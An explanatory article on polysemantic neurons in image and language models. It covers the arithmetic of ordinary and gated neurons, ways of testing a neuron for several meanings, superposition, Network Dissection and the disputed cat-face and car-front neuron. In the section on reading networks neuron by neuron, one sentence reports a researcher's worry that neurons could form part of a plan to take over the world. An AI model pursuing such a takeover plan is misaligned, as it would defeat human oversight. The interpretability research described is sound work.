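# Empirical evidence for polysemantic neurons in vision and language models

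## What a polysemantic neuron is

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds strongly to two or more kinds of input with no evident connection. For example, neuron 1929 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, responds strongly to pictures of lipstick and of wild boars. Neuron 1506 in the same layer responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts both examples from *PURE* (Dreyer and colleagues, 2024), which proposed splitting such a neuron into several "virtual" neurons with one meaning each, by finding the part of the network that drives it for each kind of input.

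The name comes from linguistics, where a polysemous word has several senses. Researchers have described polysemantic neurons in image classifiers, in language models and in models that handle both pictures and text. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the best-known cases, and that the inputs in those cases mostly did have something in common. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and he helped write several of the original case studies.

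### The arithmetic of a neuron

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer between the two (a hidden layer) holds many small units that do the same simple calculation with different numbers. Such a unit is a neuron, the number it puts out for a given input is its activation, and the neuron "fires" when this number is large. For an ordinary neuron the calculation is

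a = act(w·x + b)

Here x is the vector, or list of numbers, from the previous layer, and w is a list of weights of the same length, learned in training. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A constant b shifts the sum, and act is a fixed activation function. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the input (3, 1) gives a sum of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4. The input (1, 4) gives 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, so the activation is 0. In effect, the neuron measures how far the input points in the direction w, and outputs zero below a threshold.

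In a convolutional network such as the image model ResNet-50, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image and produces a grid of activations. Researchers call this grid a channel and usually count it as one neuron with one activation per position.

Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. Each block of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on every token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the standard MLP layer as W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the token's vector and σ is the activation function. W₁ maps the vector to a much wider hidden layer, and W₂ maps the result back. Each row of W₁ is the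 w of one neuron. That neuron multiplies the matching column of W₂ by its activation and adds the result to the token's vector. A neuron in a language model therefore has an input side (what makes it fire) and an output side (what its firing does).

It is not obvious that a single neuron should mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that multiplying every word embedding (the vector with which a word enters a language model) by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, gives a model with exactly the same behavior. Single coordinates of a word embedding therefore have no special status. An activation function removes this freedom to change coordinates because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting basis a privileged basis, and they normally reserve the word "neuron" for the coordinates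 of such a basis.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity to the same freedom to change coordinates, but acknowledges that activation functions push meaning towards single neurons to some extent. This seems to weaken the argument considerably. Free choice of coordinates explains why nobody expects coordinate 212 of a word embedding to have a meaning, but not why lipstick and boars share a neuron in a layer where the coordinates are special.

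### Gated neurons and their two poles

Many recent language models use a neuron with two sets of input weights:

a = act(g·x)(u·x)

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, list Llama, OLMo and Gemma among them. The weights g form a gate. In Llama and OLMo the activation function is Swish, which multiplies a number z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The second factor, u·x, passes through no activation function and can have either sign. A few values show the consequence:

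| g·x | Swish(g·x) | u·x | activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 3.93 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | −0.07 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.8 |

When the gate is open, the sign of u·x decides whether the neuron's activation is strongly positive or strongly negative. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative. A strongly positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the token's vector, and a strongly negative one subtracts it. The small values in the last two rows usually look negligible, but Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in which the slight negative dip of Swish clearly matters.

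Cammarata calls the two sides neuron poles and counts them separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, likewise treat every gated neuron as two features, one per sign, for a geometric reason. When the activation is large, the neuron behaves almost like the product (g·x)(u·x). This product is most positive for inputs along g + u, where both factors are large and have the same sign, and most negative, with the gate still open, for inputs along g − u. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so the feature at one pole need not resemble the feature at the other.

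A neuron's two poles sometimes share a topic. In an illustration by Gerstner and Schütze, the gate detects that a verb is likely to come next, and u detects the expectation that the next word is "review". The positive pole then means that a verb is coming and may well be "review", while the negative pole means that a verb is coming and is not "review". Most people would call that one topic with two signs. Another neuron might have a clear meaning at each pole but no link between them, which makes it polysemantic as a neuron but monosemantic at each pole. Any count of polysemantic neurons therefore depends on whether the researcher counted whole neurons or individual poles.

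### When two inputs count as unrelated

Elhage and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to several unrelated features. A monosemantic neuron, by contrast, responds to only one concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its activation.

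A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "curve" or "French text". Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and say they could not settle on one, but they lean towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. This definition is nearly circular, because it explains mixed neurons in small networks in terms of clean neurons in larger ones.

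The formal definition in the survey by Barez and colleagues is stricter in that a large activation for two concepts is not enough; interventions on those activations must also change the model's behavior for both. A neuron that activates for boars but has no effect downstream would not qualify. The definition is looser in that the two concepts need only be "distinct", whereas the surrounding text refers to concepts that appear unrelated from a human perspective. Dogs and wolves, for example, are distinct concepts, but few people would call them unrelated.

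Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends mostly on whether the inputs it responds to are unrelated, which is a matter of judgment. Several kinds of neuron can be mistaken for polysemantic ones on a quick inspection.

A neuron that responds to a broad concept can look polysemantic. A neuron for animals will fire on jellyfish, horses and beetles, and a researcher who sees only those three pictures may not see what connects them. Cammarata reports that smaller image models have such broad neurons. For instance, a smaller model may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger model has separate neurons for specific cars. A neuron for a broad concept should also fire on the cases in between, so an animal neuron should fire on frogs too. If a neuron fires on jellyfish and horses but on no other animal, "animal" is the wrong description.

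**Related alternatives.** A neuron may fire on dogs or wolves and on little else. Strictly, this is a disjunction ("dog or wolf"), but the two look alike and treating them alike is useful to a network. Relatedness comes in degrees, though. The pairs dog and wolf, dog and sheep, dog and leash, and dog and car run roughly from most to least related, and no measurement on the neuron shows where "related" stops. Cammarata's audits put neurons with two related functions in a separate class, though a stricter reader could count them as polysemantic.

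A neuron that fires on an English word and its French translation responds to two different strings of letters with the same meaning. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages as a case where the number of concepts a neuron responds to depends on what one treats as a single concept.

The reverse also occurs, when one word form has several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that fire on a word such as "bank" whether the sentence concerns money or a river. It scores each neuron by dividing the difference between its average activations on the two senses by the spread of its activations. A neuron that scores above 2 counts as selective for one sense, and a reasonably active neuron that scores below 0.5 counts as insensitive to sense. For example, a neuron that averages 3.0 on the financial sentences and 2.9 on the river sentences, with a spread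 of 0.5, would score 0.2. Sorting its inputs by topic would show a mix of finance and landscape, even though the neuron detects only the word.

Whether a neuron has one meaning or several also depends on which responses count as strong. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that responds to the *Titanic* and, at weaker activations, also to sea voyages in general and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this effect by testing how easily a judge can tell one unit's examples from another's. When the examples came only from the top of each neuron's range, neurons scored about as well as the features of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate an MLP layer with parts that are easier to interpret. When the examples came from the whole range, the neurons scored noticeably worse.

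*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automates this judgement. A separate model turns each of a neuron's examples into a vector that represents the example's meaning, and a clustering program splits these vectors into two groups. The neuron's polysemanticity score rises as the groups' summed vectors diverge. This makes the judgement repeatable, which is useful when there are thousands of neurons to score. But the score depends on the second model, because two pictures count as unrelated when that model places them far apart. If its vectors reflect objects more than outlines, a neuron that responds to a particular outline will look as though it responds to a mixture of objects.

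Something like this may have happened with human judges. The most famous polysemantic neuron fires on cat faces and on the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now interprets it as a detector of V-shaped contours. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's general conclusion that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". Barez and colleagues allow for the same possibility by defining a concept as something that need not have any natural human description. The opposite danger is that, with enough ingenuity, one can find a phrase that covers almost any two things. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic.

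### Polysemanticity and superposition

Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity researchers observe. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others, so each neuron has to serve several features. The overlap causes some interference, but it stays small if each feature is rare, because two of them seldom appear together. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, when a layer has enough dimensions for all its features. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent only two features, lipstick as the activations (3, 2) and boar as (2, 3). Both neurons fire for both features, but simple sums still recover each feature exactly. With activations p and q, (3p − 2q)/5 is 1 for lipstick and 0 for boar, and (3q − 2p)/5 is the opposite. If the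 same two neurons also represented a third independent feature, that would be superposition, and no such sums could recover all three. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish superposition, and they cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemanticity arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. Cammarata proposes an alternative explanation he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one pattern and then extends during training to related ones, until the first and last patterns look unrelated.

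### Reading a network neuron by neuron

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that people know the exact mathematics of every neuron in a trained network but not why the network behaves as it does. If every neuron had one meaning, a researcher could label the neurons and read the weights between them as statements, such as "this wheel detector and this window detector feed that car detector." Polysemantic neurons make the weights ambiguous. If a neuron that responds to both lipstick and boars has a strong weight to a later neuron, that connection could concern cosmetics, wildlife or both. A path through three neurons with two meanings each has eight possible readings.

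Many researchers responded by giving up the neuron as the unit of study. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. For each input, it produces a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and each nonzero number is the amount of one direction to add. Researchers hope that each direction has a single meaning even where the neurons do not. But the autoencoder only approximates the layer's activations, and Barez and colleagues note that many of the features it finds may be illusory or have no causal role. They add that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding them does not establish why the neurons looked mixed.

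Whether this detour is necessary depends largely on how many neurons are polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many features in 13 published transcoders closely match single neurons, which suggests that researchers may have given up on studying single neurons too early, at least in later layers, where most of the matches occur. Researchers would still have work to do even if most neurons had one clear meaning. In the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

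## How a neuron is tested for more than one meaning

To test a neuron, a researcher feeds the network a set of inputs, records the neuron's activation on each, and looks for common traits among the inputs that activate it. The tests differ mainly in where the inputs come from. A researcher can pick the examples in a dataset that activate the neuron most, sample examples from across its whole range of activation, generate inputs with an algorithm, or write them by hand.

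An invented neuron makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a researcher runs a million snippets of text through a language model, and one neuron responds as follows:

| Kind of text | Snippets | Activation | Share of the neuron's total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 10,000 | 8 to 10, average 9 | 18% |
| DNA strings | 1,000 | 5 to 7, average 6 | 1% |
| Many unrelated things | 200,000 | 1 to 3, average 2 | 81% |
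| Everything else | 789,000 | 0 | 0% |

The researcher does not know in advance that this neuron has two meanings, legal text and DNA, and that it also responds weakly, without any pattern, to many other things.

### Top-activating examples

Researchers often start by ranking the inputs in a dataset by how strongly they activate the neuron and examining the top ten or twenty. If the inputs are images, they also have to work out which part of each image activated the neuron. *DUNE* (2026), a method for disentangling polysemantic neurons, ranks single positions instead of whole images, so one image can appear several times if different parts of it activate the neuron. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* crops each image to remove any part whose estimated contribution is less than 1% of the largest. Without the crop, a viewer might mistake the grass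 behind a dog for the trigger. For a gated neuron, researchers also need a second list, of the inputs that produce its most negative activations.

For the invented neuron, the top 20 snippets are all legal text, so the researcher would label the neuron "legal text" with some confidence. The first DNA string appears at rank 10,001. *DUNE* assumes that the regions that most strongly activate a polysemantic unit will include different concepts. This assumption is reasonable when two triggers excite a neuron about equally, but it fails here because no list of practical length would reach the DNA strings.

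Automated labelling can also miss some of a neuron's meanings when the language model writing the label sees only the examples that activate the neuron most strongly. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds that methods which write an explanation in a single pass struggle with neurons that respond to several concepts. The explanation score, which compares activations predicted from the label with the real ones, can expose a bad label, but only if the scoring examples include a meaning the label missed.

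### One neuron in four datasets

The choice of dataset matters as much as the length of the list. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed 624,712 sentences to BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector at a special marker that stands for the whole sentence and treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron. They then picked neurons at random and, for each one, read the ten sentences with the highest activation in each dataset.

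In the Quora data, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering data, it responded most strongly to sentences that began with a date and were about historical events. In the novels, it responded most strongly to sentences about characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had searched only one of these datasets would have reported that the neuron had one clear meaning.

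To check that the patterns were real, two annotators examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a neuron's top-ten list or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 top-ten lists, but in only 4 of the 29 random draws. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked the sentences along random directions in the 768-dimensional space, and both annotators found patterns there just as often, in 27 of 33 cases, so the earlier result does not show that neurons have 2.5 meanings each. They explain this mostly by the geometry of the space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far edge of a dataset, in almost any direction, tend to be neighbors and to resemble one another. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the rest also took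 48% of all top-ten places, although the illusion persisted without them. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

According to *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), the study shows that none of the concepts found in single datasets reflects what a neuron encodes. This seems slightly too strong. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often common words appeared in five successive bands of activation. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for about a quarter of neuron-word pairs. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is some evidence of directions with a stable meaning.

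Another reason to be cautious about applying the result to other neurons is that these 768 coordinates, unlike the neurons of an MLP layer, have no activation function applied to each one separately. The warning about datasets still applies to both the coordinates and MLP neurons. A researcher who searched only court rulings would call the invented neuron a legal neuron, and one who searched only genetics papers would call it a DNA neuron. In a collection of novels containing neither kind of text, the top ten would all score around 3, and a researcher who looked hard enough might still find a theme.

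### Sampling the whole range

A researcher can also read examples from the middle and bottom of the range, but she has to decide how to divide it. Suppose she cuts the invented neuron's range into five bands of equal width (0 to 2, 2 to 4, and so on) and reads 20 snippets from each. The top band contains only legal text, the next two contain only DNA, and the lowest two are a jumble, so she finds the second meaning. If she instead puts 200,000 snippets in each band, the top band holds 10,000 legal snippets, 1,000 DNA strings and 189,000 others. Twenty random draws from it would include at least one DNA string only about one time in ten.

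Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a similar case in the last group of layers of ResNet-50. Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Neuron 140 responds to different kinds of bird at different activations, so Oikarinen and Weng consider it mostly monosemantic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a comparable pattern in the language model GPT-2, where examples from the bottom, middle and top of a neuron's activation range differed in topic. In most polysemantic neurons, the activations for different topics had limited overlap.

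Oikarinen and Weng tested whether a neuron's lower activations matter to the network. They set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss (the network's error measure) on every image in a standard test set. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting from the images that activated the neuron most. The top 15 images, the number one popular labelling method uses, accounted for 0.258% of the average neuron's total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

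Each of those top 15 images still had roughly nine times the effect of an average image, so strong activations matter more. The measure also ignores signs, so many tiny, inconsequential changes can add up across 50,000 images. Even with some allowance for this, a label that covers only the top 15 images leaves out most of what the neuron does.

Weak responses can also make a neuron seem to have more meanings than it does. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) notes that Mu and Andreas classed 31% of neurons as polysemantic from their highest activations. Over the full range of activations, the figure rose to about 85%, but the rule had also changed, so that a neuron counted as polysemantic unless its descriptions in every activation band were related. In the lowest bands, those descriptions were often lists of colors, such as "black or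 blue or grey", that covered nearly the whole dataset. Much of the increase may therefore come from background responses rather than second meanings.

### Images made to excite a neuron

Dataset examples show what accompanies a strong activation, which may differ from what causes it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes an alternative that starts from an image of random noise, computes how each small change to the image would affect the neuron's activation, and changes the image to raise it. After many repetitions, the image shows something the neuron responds to very strongly. On its own, this procedure produces noisy patterns that activate the neuron but look like nothing in real life, so researchers add constraints, such as requiring that the image still activate the neuron when shifted or rotated slightly.

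Plain optimization usually gives one extreme example, which is little use for finding a second meaning. Olah and colleagues therefore optimize a batch of images together and reward differences between them. With A(xₐ) for the neuron's activation on image a, and λ for the weight on diversity, the procedure maximizes

Σₐ A(xₐ) + λC, where C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

Gₐ is the Gram matrix of image a in the neuron's layer. Its entry for channels i and j is the product of their activations at each position, summed over all positions, so the matrix records which channels are active together, regardless of where in the image. The cosine compares two of these matrices, flattened into vectors. It is 1 when one matrix is a scaled copy of the other and 0 when the vectors are orthogonal.

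The diversity term does not always reveal a mixture. For one neuron in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), an image classifier, optimization without the term produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron mostly detected fur texture. The dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon with a similar texture and color. For a neuron in a later layer, the diverse images contained cats, foxes and cars.

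Words come in discrete units, so nobody can adjust a text by tiny steps as one adjusts a pixel, but the arithmetic is easy to follow on the invented neuron if one imagines a version of the method for text. Suppose the best possible legal passage reaches an activation of 14, a second style of legal passage 13, and the best DNA string 9. Suppose also that the cosine is 1 for two copies of the same passage, 0.5 for the two legal styles, and 0 for legal text and DNA. Each pair counts twice in C, so a batch of two scores:

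| Batch | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same legal passage twice | 28 − 2λ | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| Two styles of legal text | 27 − λ | 27 | 25 | 22 |
| Legal text and DNA | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

At a weight of 2, the researcher would see, for example, contracts and statutes and conclude that the neuron has one broad meaning, while at 5 she would see the DNA. But a high weight can also make images differ by adding irrelevant material. Olah and colleagues report that unrelated details such as eyes can appear. If padding a legal passage with irrelevant text lowered its activation only to 13 and the cosine to 0.1, that batch would score 26 at λ = 5 and beat the DNA.

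### Inputs constructed to separate two triggers

A researcher who suspects that a neuron has two triggers can write inputs that contain one without the other. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) similarly says that any good description should make sense on diverse data, possibly including artificial examples meant to test it.

The researcher might notice, for example, that contracts often have long passages in capitals and that DNA strings are nothing but capitals. Perhaps the invented neuron simply detects runs of capital letters. The two explanations agree about the examples she has already seen, but not about some that she can write:

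| Constructed text | Expected if the neuron detects legal text and DNA | Expected if it detects runs of capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with passages in capitals | 9 | 9 |
| The same contract in lower case | 9 | 2 |
| DNA string in capitals | 6 | 6 |
| The same string in lower case | 6 | 2 |
| Random capitals that are not DNA | 2 | 6 |

For the neuron as defined here, the results would match the middle column, and the researcher could reject capital letters as the explanation. However, changing a DNA string to lower case also changes how the model splits it into tokens, so a drop in activation might come from unfamiliar tokens rather than the missing capitals. The test would also miss the neuron's response to DNA if the researcher never suspected it, because she wouldn't think to include a DNA string.

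A few real images play this role in the dispute over the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. The Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The dobermann result is evidence against describing one of its triggers as "animal faces", and the pool table result suggests that shape matters. According to IBTimes UK, Cammarata also found that rounded shapes make the neuron respond less. This tests his hypothesis better than more pointed objects would, because a neuron with separate meanings for cats and cars would have no obvious reason to respond less to round things.

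### Missing a meaning, or counting one too many

A researcher misses a neuron's second meaning when examples of it activate the neuron too weakly, are too rare or are absent from the dataset. The invented neuron responds less strongly to DNA strings than to legal text, and the strings are also rarer, so a short list of top examples misses them. Finding them takes a broad dataset and separate samples from each range of activation. Labeled data can also help, as in sparse probing, where researchers test how well a few neurons predict a labeled property, but someone still has to think of labeling DNA.

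The opposite error is to count two meanings when the neuron has one that the researcher has not recognized. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like random letters. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words. More examples of the same kind would not have corrected his impression, because he could not see what they shared until he decoded them.

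Searching more widely for inputs that activate a neuron makes it less likely that a second meaning is missed, but more likely that one meaning is mistaken for several, since a longer list of triggers nearly always looks more mixed. Describing the triggers more broadly has the opposite effect. For example, "formal sequences with strict rules" would cover both contracts and DNA, but a hypothetical neuron with that single meaning would also have to fire strongly on chess notation and computer code. Dreyer and colleagues also check whether the two kinds of input reach the neuron through different parts of the network.

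## Vision neurons that respond to unrelated images

Researchers who study image classifiers first had to determine whether single neurons are easier to interpret than arbitrary combinations of neurons. If they aren't, there is no reason to expect each neuron to have one meaning, and a neuron that responds to two unrelated things is unsurprising. The first experiment suggested that single neurons are no easier to interpret, but a more careful experiment four years later suggested the opposite.

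### Single neurons and random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random combinations of neurons in the same layer. For an image x, a layer produces a list of activations φ(x). The activation of neuron i is the product ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ has a 1 in place i and zeros everywhere else. Replacing eᵢ with a random vector v gives a randomly weighted sum of all the activations in the layer. Szegedy and colleagues found the images left out of training that had the highest values of each product, and checked by eye whether those images had anything in common.

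Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated single neurons with the images that most activated random directions in the space of activations. For handwritten digits, the images in both cases shared a visible feature. The top images for one neuron were 0s, 5s and 6s, which all have a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. The result was similar for AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

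One of the four illustrated digit neurons is labeled as responding to either an upper round stroke or a lower straight one. Nearly all the images that activate it most are 2s, which have both strokes, so it probably responded to one pattern rather than two.

The evidence for the general conclusion was thin, consisting of a few rows of images with no count of how often a random direction failed to show a pattern. It also covered only the images with the highest activations, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of inspection does not explain what happens on other inputs. The annotators who later found patterns along random directions in BERT faced the same problem.

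### Counting detectors before and after a rotation

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored neurons instead of judging them by eye. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colors. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they mark which part of a picture is the dog and which is the grass.

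They then treated each unit as if its job were to mark one concept in every image. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marked the region M(x) above the threshold. Finally, they compared this region with the region L(x) that carries the label for a given concept:

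IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

IoU stands for intersection over union, and the sums run over the images in the dataset. For example, if a unit marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 800, and 300 pixels are in both regions, the union is 1,500 pixels and the IoU is 0.2. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, because if the unit and the concept cover equally large regions, an overlap of about 8% of each region is enough. A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has detectors for.

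Bau and colleagues rotated the coordinates of a layer to test whether single units are special. Suppose a layer has only two units, one that outputs 10 for dogs and 0 for cars, and one that does the reverse. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The sum outputs 7.1 for both dogs and cars, while the difference outputs 7.1 for dogs and −7.1 for cars. A later layer can undo the rotation exactly, so no information is lost, but the layer now has a polysemantic unit where it had none before.

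Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, so each new unit was a random mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer concept detectors than the original, but it should have had about as many if interpretable concepts lay in most directions. When they tried smaller rotations, the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew.

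In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two further AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and interpretability fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a network on rotated and unrotated activations, reaching 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A network can therefore do its task about equally well when its units are less interpretable, which makes it more striking that ordinary training produces interpretable ones.

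The two experiments disagree partly because they used different inputs. Szegedy and colleagues examined only the top images, whereas the IoU score covers every image in which the unit exceeds its threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe one random mixture that looked like a very consistent head detector in its top images but had a lower IoU than the best single unit over the whole dataset.

Szegedy and colleagues showed only that some random directions are interpretable, whereas Bau and colleagues counted them. Even the rotated layer still had about a fifth as many detectors as the original, so a search through random directions would have found some interpretable ones. *Feature Visualization* likewise reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons do.

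A third difference is that Bau and colleagues only scored matches to concepts named in Broden. A direction whose top images share some other pattern would have seemed meaningful to Szegedy and colleagues but scored badly with Bau and colleagues. But this affects single units too, so it probably does not explain a drop of 80%. On balance, *Network Dissection* is much better evidence on whether single neurons are special.

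Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each unit, so a label does not show that the unit has only one meaning. Bau and colleagues note that a unit might detect several concepts. The threshold for a match is only 0.04, so a neuron that responds equally to cats and cars could easily pass as a cat detector. Among the units that passed, Zhou and colleagues point out one in GoogLeNet that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They call these generalizations of a concept rather than mixtures, which makes sense for the second unit because a jet's body is roughly a white ellipsoid.

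Human raters accepted a written description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. The other 62 had none, either because they responded to a mixture of unrelated images or because nobody had found the right words to describe them.

### Units with several facets

Meanwhile, other researchers had found units that responded to more than their top images showed. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a unit whose top nine images were all human faces, but which also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. Most people would just widen the unit's label from "human face" to "face".

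Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, looked for such variety systematically in a version of AlexNet. For a neuron in a hidden layer, they took the 1,000 images or image patches that activated it most, from a set of 50,000 images. They grouped these by the similarity of the layer's activations, usually into ten clusters, and averaged the 15 images closest to the center of each cluster. They then used each average, instead of random noise, as the starting point for optimizing an image to excite the neuron, hoping that the finished image would be of the same type as the starting image.

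The clearest results came from the output neurons, each of which is trained to respond to one class. The neuron for "grocery store" produced images of rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the parking lot. These images look very different, but they all fit the label. Nguyen and colleagues called such neurons multifaceted.

Hidden neurons have no such label. Visualizing one neuron in the first fully connected layer produced an image that looked like a scuba diver combined with a turtle. The 15 images that activated it most included divers and turtles, but also whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested that "something underwater" might be the best description. This is an early example of an apparent mixture that made more sense when the researchers looked at more images.

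Nguyen and colleagues did not claim to know why some neurons appeared to respond to unrelated images. The clusters may have been impure, and the optimization may have blended images that a better method would have kept apart. Alternatively, the neuron might really be an amalgam, or represent an abstract concept that helps to recognize many classes. Two further methods for tracing which parts of an image had activated such neurons did not settle which explanation was right. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists their work among those that note neurons firing on apparently unrelated concepts, but the original discussion is more hesitant.

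The method also cannot determine how many meanings a neuron has. It divides the images into as many clusters as the researcher chooses, so ten clusters always give ten "facets", and Nguyen and colleagues list the true number as an open question. Sometimes the optimization produced similar results regardless of the starting image. For one neuron, starting images of a white photocopier and a truck both turned into what looked like a yellow dog.

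### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

The most famous candidate for a true mixture is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). *Feature Visualization* (2017) presented it as a strange mixture of ideas after optimization with a diversity term produced images of cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made it the standard example of polysemanticity and described it as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs.

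*Zoom In* is a mostly optimistic essay whose main claim is that the neurons of an image classifier usually have an understandable meaning, and that researchers can read the weights between them as small algorithms. Polysemantic neurons were the major exception, so the researchers had to consider whether the cat-and-car neuron was an ordinary neuron whose meaning they had missed.

They rejected the possibility that the neuron responds to some subtle property that cats and cars share, because the optimized images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. An optimization procedure adds a detail only if it increases the objective. If the neuron responded to a shared property, the procedure should have drawn that property, and there would be no obvious reason for whiskers to appear.

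The whiskers show that cat details raise the neuron's activation, but they do not rule out that it responds to a shape the cats and cars share. A neuron this deep in the network receives input from earlier neurons, many of which already respond to things like eyes, fur and windows. It could detect a particular shape by adding up the evidence from such parts, and a shape with whiskers would then excite it more than a bare outline. The diversity term could also have exaggerated the contrast between the cats and the cars.

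The same essay sets a much higher standard for neurons that detect curves. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for that interpretation:

- Optimized images show curves.
- The dataset images that excite the neurons contain curves in the expected orientation.
- Artificial drawings of curves excite the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly.
- When a picture rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation takes over.
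- The incoming weights form a recognizable procedure for detecting curves.
- Later neurons use the output for things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
- A set of weights written by hand on this understanding behaves much like the original.

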